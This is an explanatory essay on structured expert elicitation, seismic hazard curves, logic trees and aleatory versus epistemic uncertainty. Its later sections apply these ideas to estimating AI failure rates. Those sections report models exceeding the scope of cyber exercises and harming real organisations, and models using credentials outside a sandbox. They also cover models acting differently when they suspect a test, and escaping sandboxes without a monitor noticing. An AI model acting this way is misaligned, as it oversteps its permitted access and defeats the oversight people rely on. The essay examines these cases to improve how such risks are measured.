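# Structured Expert Elicitation for Predictions That Cannot Be Tested, from Seismic Hazard to AI

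## Why some predictions rest on expert judgement

Structured expert elicitation is a family of formal procedures for collecting probability judgements from several experts and combining them into one documented estimate. Engineers and regulators use it when they need a number that neither theory nor experiment can supply. Much of the method developed through efforts to estimate how hard the ground under a nuclear power plant might shake.

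A nuclear reactor has to withstand shaking expected at its site only once in 10,000 years or less often. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reports that instruments had recorded earthquakes in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains for only 30 to 40 years by the early 1990s, and that historical accounts went back about 300 years. Theory could not make up for the short record, because scientists did not understand the sources of earthquakes well in most of the eastern states, according to *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The plants were already running, so someone still had to estimate the hazard.

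### Reading a hazard curve

That figure comes from a hazard curve. The horizontal axis shows levels of shaking, usually the peak acceleration of the ground, in centimetres per second squared or as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration of gravity (981 cm/s²). The curve's height at each level is the annual frequency of exceedance, the average number of times a year that shaking at the site exceeds that level. A frequency of 0.0001 a year means once in 10,000 years on average, so the chance is one in ten thousand every year, including this one.

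Analysts build the curve by adding up every earthquake that could matter:

λ(a) = Σ ν ∫∫ P(A ≥ a | m, r) f(r | m) f(m) dr dm

The sum runs over the zones or faults that produce earthquakes. For each one, ν is the yearly number of earthquakes above some threshold, such as magnitude 5. Of these earthquakes, f(m) is the share at each magnitude m, and f(r | m) is the share of those of magnitude m at each distance r from the site. P(A ≥ a | m, r) is the chance that an earthquake of that magnitude at that distance shakes the site at level a or more. Analysts take it from a ground-motion model, a formula for how shaking grows with magnitude and fades with distance. So the calculation needs experts on where and how often earthquakes happen, and experts on how the ground carries the shaking.

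Different experts supply different inputs, and each set of inputs gives its own curve. The outcome is a whole sheaf of curves, which analysts summarise by percentiles. If the 85th percentile curve stands at some height, the analysts are 85 per cent confident that the true curve lies below it. The 50th percentile is the median. The mean is the average of all the curves, each counted according to the credence it receives. Sobel's figures for the Arkansas plant, here turned from frequencies into years and rounded, show how far apart these summaries can lie:

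| Peak acceleration exceeded | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm/s² | once in 13,000 years | once in 1,900 years | once in 790 years | once in 500 years |
| 250 cm/s² | once in 700,000 years | once in 61,000 years | once in 14,000 years | once in 8,800 years |
| 1,000 cm/s² | once in 380 million years | once in 6 million years | once in 580,000 years | once in 480,000 years |

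The mean frequency is well above the median, and the gap widens as the shaking gets stronger, from a factor of about two in the top row to about ten in the bottom row. This happens when numbers span several powers of ten, because the largest few contribute nearly all of the total. Interpolating between Sobel's values gives the shaking that Arkansas should expect once in 10,000 years as roughly 210 cm/s² on the mean curve and 115 on the median, so an engineer using the mean curve would design for nearly twice the shaking.

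### Two studies of the same sites

In 1886 a large earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina. In 1982 the US Geological Survey wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, suggesting it assess how likely large earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rockies. It also recommended that the industry do its own study, and a group of utilities funded one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that covered 56 of the sites.

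Both studies relied on experts but organised them differently. Livermore consulted 11 individual experts on seismicity and five on ground motion. EPRI grouped its geoscientists into six teams and left ground motion to a small group of analysts, who held workshops, then chose and weighted three models.

Both published final results in 1989. They ranked the sites in about the same order of hazard but disagreed badly on how hazardous each site was. Livermore's mean values were consistently higher, and a National Research Council panel that later reviewed the disagreement described the mean curves as differing by orders of magnitude. The medians differed much less. Livermore's curves also spread more widely, and a wide spread raises the mean, as the Arkansas figures show.

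An early comparison by Livermore, in 1987, traced the gap between the two groups' estimates to three choices. The groups had used different minimum magnitudes and different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. These choices explained why the calculations gave different results but, as the National Research Council panel observed, not why competent scientists with much the same knowledge had used such different inputs.

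### One expert and the mean

Part of the explanation was that a single outlying expert can shift an average. Livermore paired each of its 11 seismicity experts with each of its five ground-motion experts, so each ground-motion expert contributed to 11 of the 55 combinations. A ground-motion model applies to every earthquake from every source, so one that predicts much stronger shaking can raise the entire curve.

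Suppose four experts' inputs imply that a given level of shaking occurs once in 100,000 years, and a fifth's imply once in 1,000. With equal weights, the mean frequency is about once in 4,800 years, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 per cent of it. The median is still once in 100,000 years. Budnitz and colleagues wrote that equal weighting had let one outlying expert outweigh the others in this way in some studies, and that it yields an answer nobody, including the outlier, would take for the view of the field.

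In the Livermore study, the outlier was ground-motion Expert 5. In its *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), the US Department of Energy (DOE) plotted the Livermore mean for its Savannah River nuclear site with and without this expert. For sites that had results from both the Livermore and EPRI studies, the DOE advised managers either to keep their older hazard values or to use the median curves from EPRI and from a version of Livermore that left out Expert 5's model of how shaking fades with distance.

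Both remedies risk discounting an outlier who might be right. Dropping an expert after seeing their effect on the answer also invites the suspicion that the analyst chose the answer beforehand. The median takes no account of how extreme the extreme views are. In the invented example, it would be the same if the fifth expert had said once in ten years. Budnitz and colleagues acknowledge that formal decision theory uses the mean for this reason, so that the decision reflects all the uncertainty. They add that when the uncertainty is very large, the mean alone is not enough, and decision-makers should see the whole set of curves.

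### Asking the question again

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore went back to its experts. The first time round, the seismicity experts had filled in questionnaires about the Gutenberg–Richter relation, a rule that seismologists use to link the numbers of small and large earthquakes:

log N = a − b m

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, a sets the height of the line and b its slope. Livermore had asked each expert for a, for b, and for the uncertainty in each. This went wrong at the large magnitudes, which do the damage. If b shifts by 0.1 while a stays the same, the predicted number of earthquakes changes by a factor of 2.5 at magnitude 4 and by a factor of five at magnitude 7. But an expert who believed in a steeper line would also raise a, so that the line still passed through the small earthquakes on record. Budnitz and colleagues point out that the two parameters usually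 move together, that an elicitation has to capture this link, and that the experts need to see the curves their answers imply.

On the second attempt, the Livermore team interviewed each expert in person and showed them curves drawn from the actual records beside curves produced by their earlier answers. The team then asked directly for the number of earthquakes at magnitude 3.75 and at a second magnitude, three quarters of the way from 3.75 to the largest the expert thought possible. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but every expert's stated uncertainty shrank at every magnitude.

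The ground-motion experts were also asked to estimate the shaking in particular cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 kilometres away, and the uncertainty in each estimate. Previously, they had supplied whole models.

Sobel reports that the mean hazard at 0.2 *g* fell by a factor of between 5 and 30, depending on the site. The new seismicity answers alone cut it by a factor of about five, and the new ground-motion answers alone cut it by anywhere from nothing to a factor of ten. Most of the disagreement with EPRI disappeared, but sizeable differences remained at sites on soil and those with few earthquakes.

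Better questions do not explain all of this. The ground-motion experts attended a workshop on the newest research before they answered again, so some of the fall must reflect what they learned there. Agreement between two studies also does not show that either is correct. Livermore checked the new seismicity answers against the historical record, which is a real test for the small earthquakes in the record but provides little evidence about those that come every 10,000 years.

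### The committee and its diagnosis

In early 1993 the NRC, the DOE and EPRI jointly set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. It was originally meant to reconcile the two studies, but while the sponsors were assembling it, Livermore's researchers concluded that the problem was how they had elicited the experts' inputs. The committee instead set out to write guidance for the next study, and decided not to rule on which of the two was "correct". It would judge the guidance successful if separate groups following it reached comparable results, meaning results whose wide uncertainty bands overlap.

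Budnitz and colleagues' main conclusion was that seismic hazard studies had differed more because of procedure than because of earth science. In their abstract, they attribute the differences to procedure without qualification. In the body of the report, they write only that many of the major pitfalls are procedural, and that nobody had fully explained the gap between the Livermore and EPRI studies. The weaker version fits the evidence better, because the new answers drew on new research as well as new questions.

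The faults they list are easy to recognise outside seismology. Nobody clearly owned the final result. Experts had met too little, and at Livermore the organisers had deliberately kept contact between them to a minimum, which meant that misunderstandings could be mistaken for scientific disagreement. Organisers had settled on equal weights in advance and had not checked afterwards whether they made sense. Experts had not seen what their answers led to, and some complained that the combination of their views was a "black box".

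### What makes an elicitation structured

Asking a knowledgeable colleague for a guess is also a use of expert judgement. Structured elicitation mainly adds defences against the faults above.

A structured elicitation starts with a precise question about something observable in principle, so that all the experts answer the same question. Livermore's second question meets this requirement, but its first does not. The organisers choose the experts by explicit criteria and try to cover the credible range of views. All the experts see the same data and rival models before they answer, and they record their reasons along with their numbers. Their judgements are then combined into one distribution, either by a stated rule or by a named person responsible for the result. Finally, people outside the study review it. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) requires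 a written record full enough for an outside reviewer to reproduce the analysis.

The main families differ in how they get from many judgements to one:

- The SSHAC procedure, which takes its name from the committee, has experts weigh all the models that the evidence can support, while independent reviewers look on.
- The Delphi method collects anonymous estimates over several rounds, with feedback between them.
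- The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion to Delphi and does not ask for consensus.
- Performance weighting gives experts more or less say according to how well they answer test questions whose answers the analysts already know.

AI developers face a similar mismatch between the record and the decision. Before they release a system, they have to judge how it will act in conditions that their tests have not reproduced, such as months of unsupervised work or access to equipment that no tester would give it. A system's disposition is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation, and a test samples that disposition only in the situations that somebody thought to build. The seismologists had a rule connecting small earthquakes to large ones, and 300 years of records to fit it to. No comparably established rule connects an AI system's behaviour in a test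 to its behaviour outside one, so a panel on AI would have to rely more on judgement than Livermore's experts did.

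## Two kinds of uncertainty in earthquakes and in AI behaviour

Seismologists are uncertain about how hard a site will shake for two reasons. The first is that earthquakes vary, so even a perfect model of a region would give only their frequencies, not their dates. Variation that a model treats as chance is called aleatory uncertainty. The second is that nobody has a perfect model, and competent scientists disagree about which imperfect one to use. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, including about which model is right, is called epistemic. A hazard study treats the two separately, and an analyst who mixes them up gets a different answer.

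### Chance inside a curve, doubt between curves

For a single source of earthquakes, the sum behind a hazard curve reduces to one integral:

λ(a) = ν ∫∫ P(A ≥ a | m, r) f(r | m) f(m) dr dm

All the randomness is on the right-hand side of the equation. According to Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, nobody can know in advance when or where the next earthquakes will occur, or how strongly they will shake the ground. The yearly rate ν describes the timing, the two f terms describe size and location, and P describes the shaking.

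P needs opening up. A ground-motion model supplies a median level of shaking, â, for each magnitude and distance, through a formula such as ln â = c m − d ln r + e. Earthquakes of the same size at the same distance still shake a site unequally, so the model also supplies a scatter, σ. Modellers assume that the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve around ln â, which gives

P(A ≥ a | m, r) = 1 − Φ((ln a − ln â) / σ)

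where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

At a hypothetical site, the only earthquakes that matter are magnitude 6 at 20 kilometres, and one strikes every 100 years on average. The integral then reduces to 0.01 × P. The model predicts median shaking of 0.10 *g* with a σ of 0.6. Without this scatter, shaking would never reach 0.2 *g*, and the far end of the curve, which is the part a reactor designer cares about, would not exist. With it, 12 per cent of these earthquakes exceed 0.2 *g* and about 1 per cent exceed 0.4 *g*.

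Now suppose that a second team of scientists prefers a model with a median of 0.07 *g*, and a third team one with 0.14 *g*. This disagreement is no part of the randomness, because earthquakes do not pick a model afresh each time they strike. Each model gets a curve of its own:

| Median shaking in the model | More than 0.2 *g* | More than 0.4 *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 *g* | once in 2,500 years | once in 54,000 years |
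| 0.10 *g* | once in 810 years | once in 9,600 years |
| 0.14 *g* | once in 360 years | once in 2,500 years |

Differences along a row come from chance, while those down a column come from doubt. Zanetti and colleagues split doubt into uncertainty about the values in an equation, such as a and b in the Gutenberg–Richter relation, and uncertainty about the equation's form. Analysts then give each curve a branch weight, a number for how much credence it deserves.

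The amount of random variability is itself uncertain. *Glossary of Key Terms*, from a report that updated EPRI's ground-motion model, lists four components of such a model: the median, the aleatory variability around it, and the epistemic uncertainty in each of those two.

### Why the border moves

The same glossary defines aleatory uncertainty as the kind that more data cannot reduce. That holds only while the model stays the same. Modellers usually estimate σ from recordings at many sites. The ground amplifies shaking at some sites and damps it at others, and modellers who ignore this difference count it as chance. If analysts record earthquakes with a seismometer at the reactor, they learn how the ground there responds, and part of what they had counted as chance becomes known. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, note that many authors therefore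 deny that the distinction has any theoretical standing, holding that all uncertainty becomes epistemic as knowledge grows.

Reclassifying an uncertainty from one kind to the other does not change the mean hazard curve. Suppose the differences between sites have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, on top of 0.6 for everything else. A team can widen σ to √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67, or keep σ at 0.6 and spread its branches over medians with a standard deviation of 0.3. Either way, shaking at the hypothetical site exceeds 0.4 *g* on average once in 5,200 years.

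A team counts the differences between sites twice if it does both, for instance by taking a σ of 0.67 from a published model and then adding branches for the site's response. The mean rate rises to once in 3,400 years at 0.4 *g*, and from about once in 100,000 years to once in 43,000 at 0.8 *g*. The error grows with the strength of the shaking, and it can occur even if no expert exaggerates anything. Double counting of this kind became an issue in PEGASOS, a study of Swiss reactor sites.

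In *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (2014), the earthquake scientists Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan keep the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty but define it in terms of observations that can be used for testing. They ask analysts to begin with an "experimental concept", a collection of past and future observations that the analysts judge to be exchangeable. This means that, under certain stated conditions, the order of the observations gives no information. For a reactor, the collection could be a series of years, each with or without shaking above 0.1 *g*. Aleatory uncertainty is the long-run frequency of the event in that collection, and epistemic uncertainty is not knowing that frequency. An analyst who chooses a different collection moves the boundary between the two, but has to state that choice openly.

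Marzocchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two boys and five biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If we pick a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads comes up 54 per cent of the time in the long run. If the same unknown boy tosses the same unknown coin every time, the average over the possibilities is still 0.54, but the long-run frequency will be 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, because no coin has a bias of 0.54. Rival hazard models are like the possible coins in the second case. Their mean is a reasonable summary of what the experts believe, and may be the right number to base a decision on, but it is not a prediction of how often the ground will shake.

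### When the truth lies outside all the models

Branch weights divide credence only among models that somebody has thought of. Marzocchi and Jordan add a third category, ontological error, for cases where the true frequency lies outside the range the weighted models allow. Experts cannot find this error by arguing over the weights, so they need observations.

To run the test, analysts treat the models' outputs as a sample from a wider distribution and use them to estimate that distribution. Their hypothesis is that the true frequency is one draw from it. They then calculate how probable the actual observations would be under this hypothesis, and reject it if the probability is very small. Analysts must fix the forecast before the data come in. Marzocchi and Jordan prefer this to checking a model that has already been adjusted to the observations, because it is a more severe test.

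In a simplified example, five equally credible models expect one, two, three, four and five exceedances of some modest level of shaking in a century, and the site then records seven. If only the mean of three is used, the chance of seven or more is 3.4 per cent, so a statistician using the customary 5 per cent threshold would reject the forecast. Averaged over all five models, the chance is 7.7 per cent and the forecast passes. Marzocchi and colleagues warn that testing only the mean can reject sound models in this way. If the site had recorded twelve exceedances, the chance of at least that many would have been about 0.1 per cent even when averaged over all five models, and the analysts would have to accept that every model was missing something.

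Seismologists run tests of this sort where earthquakes are plentiful. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* compares 51,625 next-day forecasts, issued by 27 models between 2007 and 2018, with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more that followed. About 95 per cent of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes and with their magnitudes, but only two thirds were consistent with their locations.

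Analysts have no such supply of data for a once-in-10,000-years event. In the simulations in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, some shaking histories exceeded the mapped level much more or much less often than predicted, even though the map's assumptions were correct by construction. A real place has only one history, so analysts can hardly tell whether a mismatch comes from chance or from a flawed map.

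### Sampling an AI system

Uncertainty about the behaviour of AI systems divides in much the same way, and the part due to chance is easier to isolate than in geology. A language model picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so it may act differently each time it is run in the same situation. Testers can run it many times in one situation and measure how often it acts in a given way.

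In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 per cent. More runs would narrow the interval but would not show how often the model does this with its safeguards on or in a different kind of work. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access as standard, so the rate comes from a setting that is no longer its default.

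A system that has passed every test may still fail at some rate. If it has passed n independent tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate, p, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 0.1 per cent, but it applies only to the setting in which the tests were run.

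Whether the bound holds outside the test conditions is an epistemic question. Suppose experts assign a 5 per cent probability to real use differing from the tests in a way that raises the failure rate to 2 per cent. That possibility adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 per cent to the expected failure rate, as much as the bound itself. Ten times as many tests would cut the bound to 0.01 per cent but leave the other 0.1 per cent unchanged. After a few thousand tests without a failure, a developer therefore learns more by questioning the 5 per cent and 2 per cent estimates, which are both judgements, than by running more tests.

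Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, as low, up from an earlier rating of very low. Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber tests, not to a higher measured failure rate.

The choice of setting matters even more when a behaviour is rare. In 2026 Anthropic learned that its models had broken into real outside systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of model runs. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

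Four incidents in 481 million runs, or about one in 120 million, should not be treated as a failure rate, because the runs are not exchangeable. All four happened in exercises built by one outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet although it had been told it was in a sealed simulation. To estimate how a model behaves in that situation, the company would have to count only the runs in which it arose, which would make the denominator far smaller and the rate far higher.

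### One failure in 10,000 tasks, or 10,000

Suppose two AI systems each carry out 10,000 tasks. System A fails each task independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 per cent, and the chance that it fails more than five times is about 0.06 per cent. System B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a faulty disposition, in which case it fails all 10,000 tasks. Otherwise its disposition is sound and it never fails.

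Both systems have an expected number of failures of one, but the standard deviation is 1 for System A and 100 for System B. System A is like the earlier game with a fresh coin for every toss, and System B is like the game that uses the same unknown coin throughout.

The two systems are very different for the people running them. System A's operators see an isolated failure, repair the damage and continue. System B's operators could rule out the fault with a single test if the fault appears in tests. If it appears only in real use, the system will pass any number of tests, and the failures will then happen together.

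Copies of one model are in System B's position because they all share one set of dispositions, whereas human employees differ in character. Different products can also share these dispositions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. A fault in the model's dispositions would be present in both, although the safeguards might block some of its effects in Fable.

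This also weakens the precaution of having one advanced AI agent review the actions of another, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as typical among developers. If the worker and reviewer each fail independently once in 10,000 times, both fail together once in 100 million times. If the reviewer is a copy of the worker with the same fault, the chance that both fail can be as high as 1 in 10,000, in which case the reviewer adds no protection.

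Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* draws a similar line between "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment. It judges severe pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice to be very unlikely. But it rates catastrophic harm from that source as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, compared with "likely" for misalignment that is already known or depends on context.

### When the model may recognise the test

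Anthropic's newest results show how much can depend on whether a frequency carries over. In November 2026 the company tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a system can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The figure for Mythos 5 had been 39 per cent.

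The improvement is large, and the 3.1 per cent is a valid frequency for that sandbox. Its implications for ordinary use are less clear. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, tests will understate how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, so the 96 per cent does not measure the effect on behaviour. cheema (2026) cites a narrower figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the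 company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI gave different explanations in October for why models newer than Mythos 5 had behaved better. One explanation was improved training, and the other was that the models were aware of being tested. Repeating the same test cannot show which is right, because the models would behave well on it under either explanation.

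Suppose, for illustration, that experts give an 80 per cent probability to the training explanation, under which the 3.1 per cent holds in real use, and 20 per cent to test awareness, under which the figure in real use is closer to Mythos 5's 39 per cent. The mean is about 10 per cent, which, as with the coins, neither explanation predicts. A developer who saw only the mean would not learn that the experts were divided between a small problem and a serious one.

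Both explanations assume that a model which suspects a test will behave the same or better, and this may be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In the original incident the people were real. So a model's belief that it is in a test can go along with worse behaviour, and a set of branches that allowed only for better behaviour would have contained an ontological error. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

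In one respect, AI developers are better placed than seismologists to catch such errors. Before release, they could publish a probability distribution for the number of sandbox violations in the first 10,000 tasks of a defined kind, then count the violations that occur. A widely used system completes 10,000 tasks quickly, whereas earthquake data for a reactor site accumulate only as the years pass. The method would work for fairly common failures but would do little for a disaster too severe to allow even once.

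It also depends on an accurate count of violations. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises another AISI experiment, in which researchers had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2, again in a pre-release version without safeguards, refused in 64 per cent of rounds. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, or roughly 16 per cent of all rounds. Earlier models had succeeded undetected in less than 15 per cent of their attempts. An operator who relied on such a monitor to count violations would miss many of them, so an overly optimistic forecast could pass its test.

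## How a logic tree combines rival models

The experts in the sandbox example disagreed about one thing, so two weights were enough to record their uncertainty. Seismic hazard experts disagree about many things at once, and their estimate depends on how those disagreements combine. They record the disagreements in a logic tree, a branching diagram in which each branch is a rival model or value with a weight. The idea goes back to a 1984 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues, according to OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a program that calculates seismic hazard. A logic tree can hold rival models of any kind, including theories of how AI training works.

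### From nodes to a mean

A node is a question that the experts cannot settle, such as how large an earthquake a fault can produce. Its branches are the possible answers, and their weights add up to 1. Each answer leads to the next question, so a complete path through the tree, or end branch, contains one answer to every question. Those answers supply all the inputs to the hazard integral, so analysts can calculate a hazard curve for each path. The curve's weight is the product of the weights along its path.

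Suppose that the experts on an invented site disagree about two questions. The largest possible magnitude is either 6.5 (weight 0.7) or 7.0 (0.3). The ground-motion model should be one that predicts low shaking (0.45), middling shaking (0.35) or high shaking (0.20). That makes six end branches, each with its own estimate of how often shaking at the site exceeds 0.3 *g*:

| Largest magnitude | Ground-motion model | Weight of end branch | Exceedances per million years | Weight × exceedances |
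|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | low | 0.315 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 6.5 | middle | 0.245 | 10 | 2.45 |
| 6.5 | high | 0.140 | 100 | 14.00 |
| 7.0 | low | 0.135 | 4 | 0.54 |
| 7.0 | middle | 0.105 | 20 | 2.10 |
| 7.0 | high | 0.060 | 200 | 12.00 |

The last column adds up to the mean, 31.7 exceedances per million years, or about 3.2 in 100,000 a year. To find the median, we order the end branches from lowest to highest frequency and add their weights until the total passes one half. The running total is 0.315, then 0.45, then 0.695, so the median is 10 per million years, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

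The high model has a fifth of the weight but contributes 26 of the 31.7 exceedances in the mean, or 82 per cent. Moving 0.10 of weight from the high model to the middle one would cut the mean by 37 per cent and leave the median unchanged. Moving 0.10 from the middle model to the low one would cut the mean by only 3 per cent but lower the median from 10 to 4.

The weights at a node can also depend on the path that leads to it. An analyst who thinks the low model is unreliable for large earthquakes can give it less weight on the magnitude 7.0 branch than on the 6.5 branch.

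### What belongs on the tree

The NRC wants a tree to capture the centre, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations, meaning the models that informed experts could support with the available evidence. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range extends to its upper and lower limits. Sandia National Laboratories quotes an American standard for risk assessments that includes a requirement in the same words.

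The NRC tells experts to leave out models they consider indefensible, rather than include them with a tiny weight to avoid being accused of ignoring them. This is partly because even a tiny weight can have a surprising effect. If the invented tree gave a weight of 0.01 to a model in which 0.3 *g* is expected once a century, the mean rate would rise from 32 to 131 per million years.

A logic tree should also include models that nobody has published. Experts tend to understate their uncertainty, and the NRC warns that the published models may cover too narrow a range. Existing models very rarely supply everything a study needs, so teams often adapt ground-motion models from other regions to local conditions, which in effect creates new models. Even published equations need converting before they can branch from the same node, because they define shaking, distance and other quantities differently.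 *On the use of logic trees for ground-motion prediction equations* reports that the results can be very sensitive to these conversions, especially the one for distance.

No numerical test can show that a logic tree has captured the centre, body and range. The NRC points out that if such a test existed, the study would be unnecessary. The NRC relies on the procedure experts use to choose the branches and weights, and on the independent reviewers who monitor that procedure.

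### What a weight means

The sum in the table is an application of the law of total probability:

P(E) = Σ P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ)

Here E is the event that shaking exceeds 0.3 *g* in a given year, Hᵢ is the proposition that end branch i is the right one, and P(Hᵢ) is that branch's weight. The law requires the branches to be mutually exclusive (no two can be right together) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must be right).

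Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that a tree's branches can be both mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive in practice. Two ground-motion models may be based on much the same recordings, and no list of models is known to be complete. Zanetti and colleagues add that the two requirements conflict, because adding branches brings a tree closer to being exhaustive but also makes it more likely that two of them are the same model in different notation. They suggest that a tree can cover every realistic value of a magnitude, but that for models it may be enough to include all those that scientists take seriously.

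Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, thinks the objection rests on a misreading. He argues that models are never true but some are better than others, and that a weight is the probability that a model is the best one on the tree. Exactly one branch must be the best, so the weights are ordinary probabilities.

This definition fixes the problem with the weights but makes the weighted mean harder to justify. Because the best of a poor set of models may still be far from the truth, P(E | Hᵢ) is no longer simply the number that model i predicts. Which model is best can also depend on what is being predicted. Zanetti and colleagues quote Grandori and colleagues (1998), who observed that one model may be more reliable for the shaking a site gets every 50 years and another for the shaking it gets every 475. Musson's definition therefore works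 only if the experts agree in advance on the quantity they want to predict.

Observations can give the weights a firmer footing, through Bayes' rule:

P(Bᵢ | A) = P(Bᵢ) P(A | Bᵢ) / P(A)

The new weight of branch Bᵢ is its old weight times the probability it gave to the observation A, divided by the average of that probability over the whole tree. Suppose that on every end branch the frequency of exceeding a level of shaking falls with the square of that level, so that the site exceeds 0.05 *g* 36 times as often as 0.3 *g*. This slope is realistic, since *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) found powers between 1.5 and 3.5 in thirty site-specific studies. Under the high model, shaking above 0.05 *g* then occurs on average once in 280 years if the largest magnitude is 6.5, and once in 140 years if it is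 7.0. If the site has gone 200 years without any, the weight of the high model falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the mean frequency of exceeding 0.3 *g* falls from 32 to 18 per million years.

The calculation assumes that a model that predicts weak shaking badly will predict strong shaking equally badly. Zanetti and colleagues note that this is hard to check because strong earthquakes are rare.

### The mean or a percentile

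A regulator has to turn the tree into one design figure. Marzocchi and colleagues describe two camps that have not been able to agree on how. McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), along with Musson, hold that the mean hazard simply is the hazard. Abrahamson and Bommer (2005) describe the hazard by its percentiles. With the same slope as before, the shaking to expect once in 10,000 years at the invented site depends heavily on the rule:

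| Rule | Design shaking |
|---|---|
| Median curve | 0.095 *g* |
| Average of the shaking on the six curves | 0.13 *g* |
| Mean curve | 0.17 *g* |
| 84th percentile curve | 0.30 *g* |

The second and third rows differ only in the order of the steps. For the third row, the mean curve, analysts average the frequencies at each level of shaking, then look up the shaking with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. For the second row, they look up the shaking at that frequency on each of the six curves, then average the results. Bommer and Scherbaum suggest that the second row's order may be more rational, given how engineers use the results.

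The estimates for the invented site are more lopsided than most, with a mean curve that gives 1.8 times the shaking of the median curve. The ratio was between 1.0 and 1.5 in most of the studies Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared.

Decision theory gives one argument for using the mean. Another is that the mean hardly changes when analysts reclassify an uncertainty, whereas percentiles shift. A National Academies panel that reviewed the SSHAC committee's guidance compared two ways of modelling earthquakes in a region with no known faults. Analysts can treat the earthquakes as random across the region, or assume an uncertain number of faults with uncertain positions and sizes. In the second approach, they count much more of the uncertainty as epistemic, so the percentile curves lie much further apart.

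In the earlier example of differences between sites, both teams found that shaking exceeds 0.4 *g* on average once in 5,200 years. The team that put the differences into σ has one curve, so every percentile gives that same answer. The team that put them into branches has an 85th percentile of once in 2,700 years. A regulator who used the 85th percentile would treat the second team's site as about twice as hazardous, although both teams know the same things.

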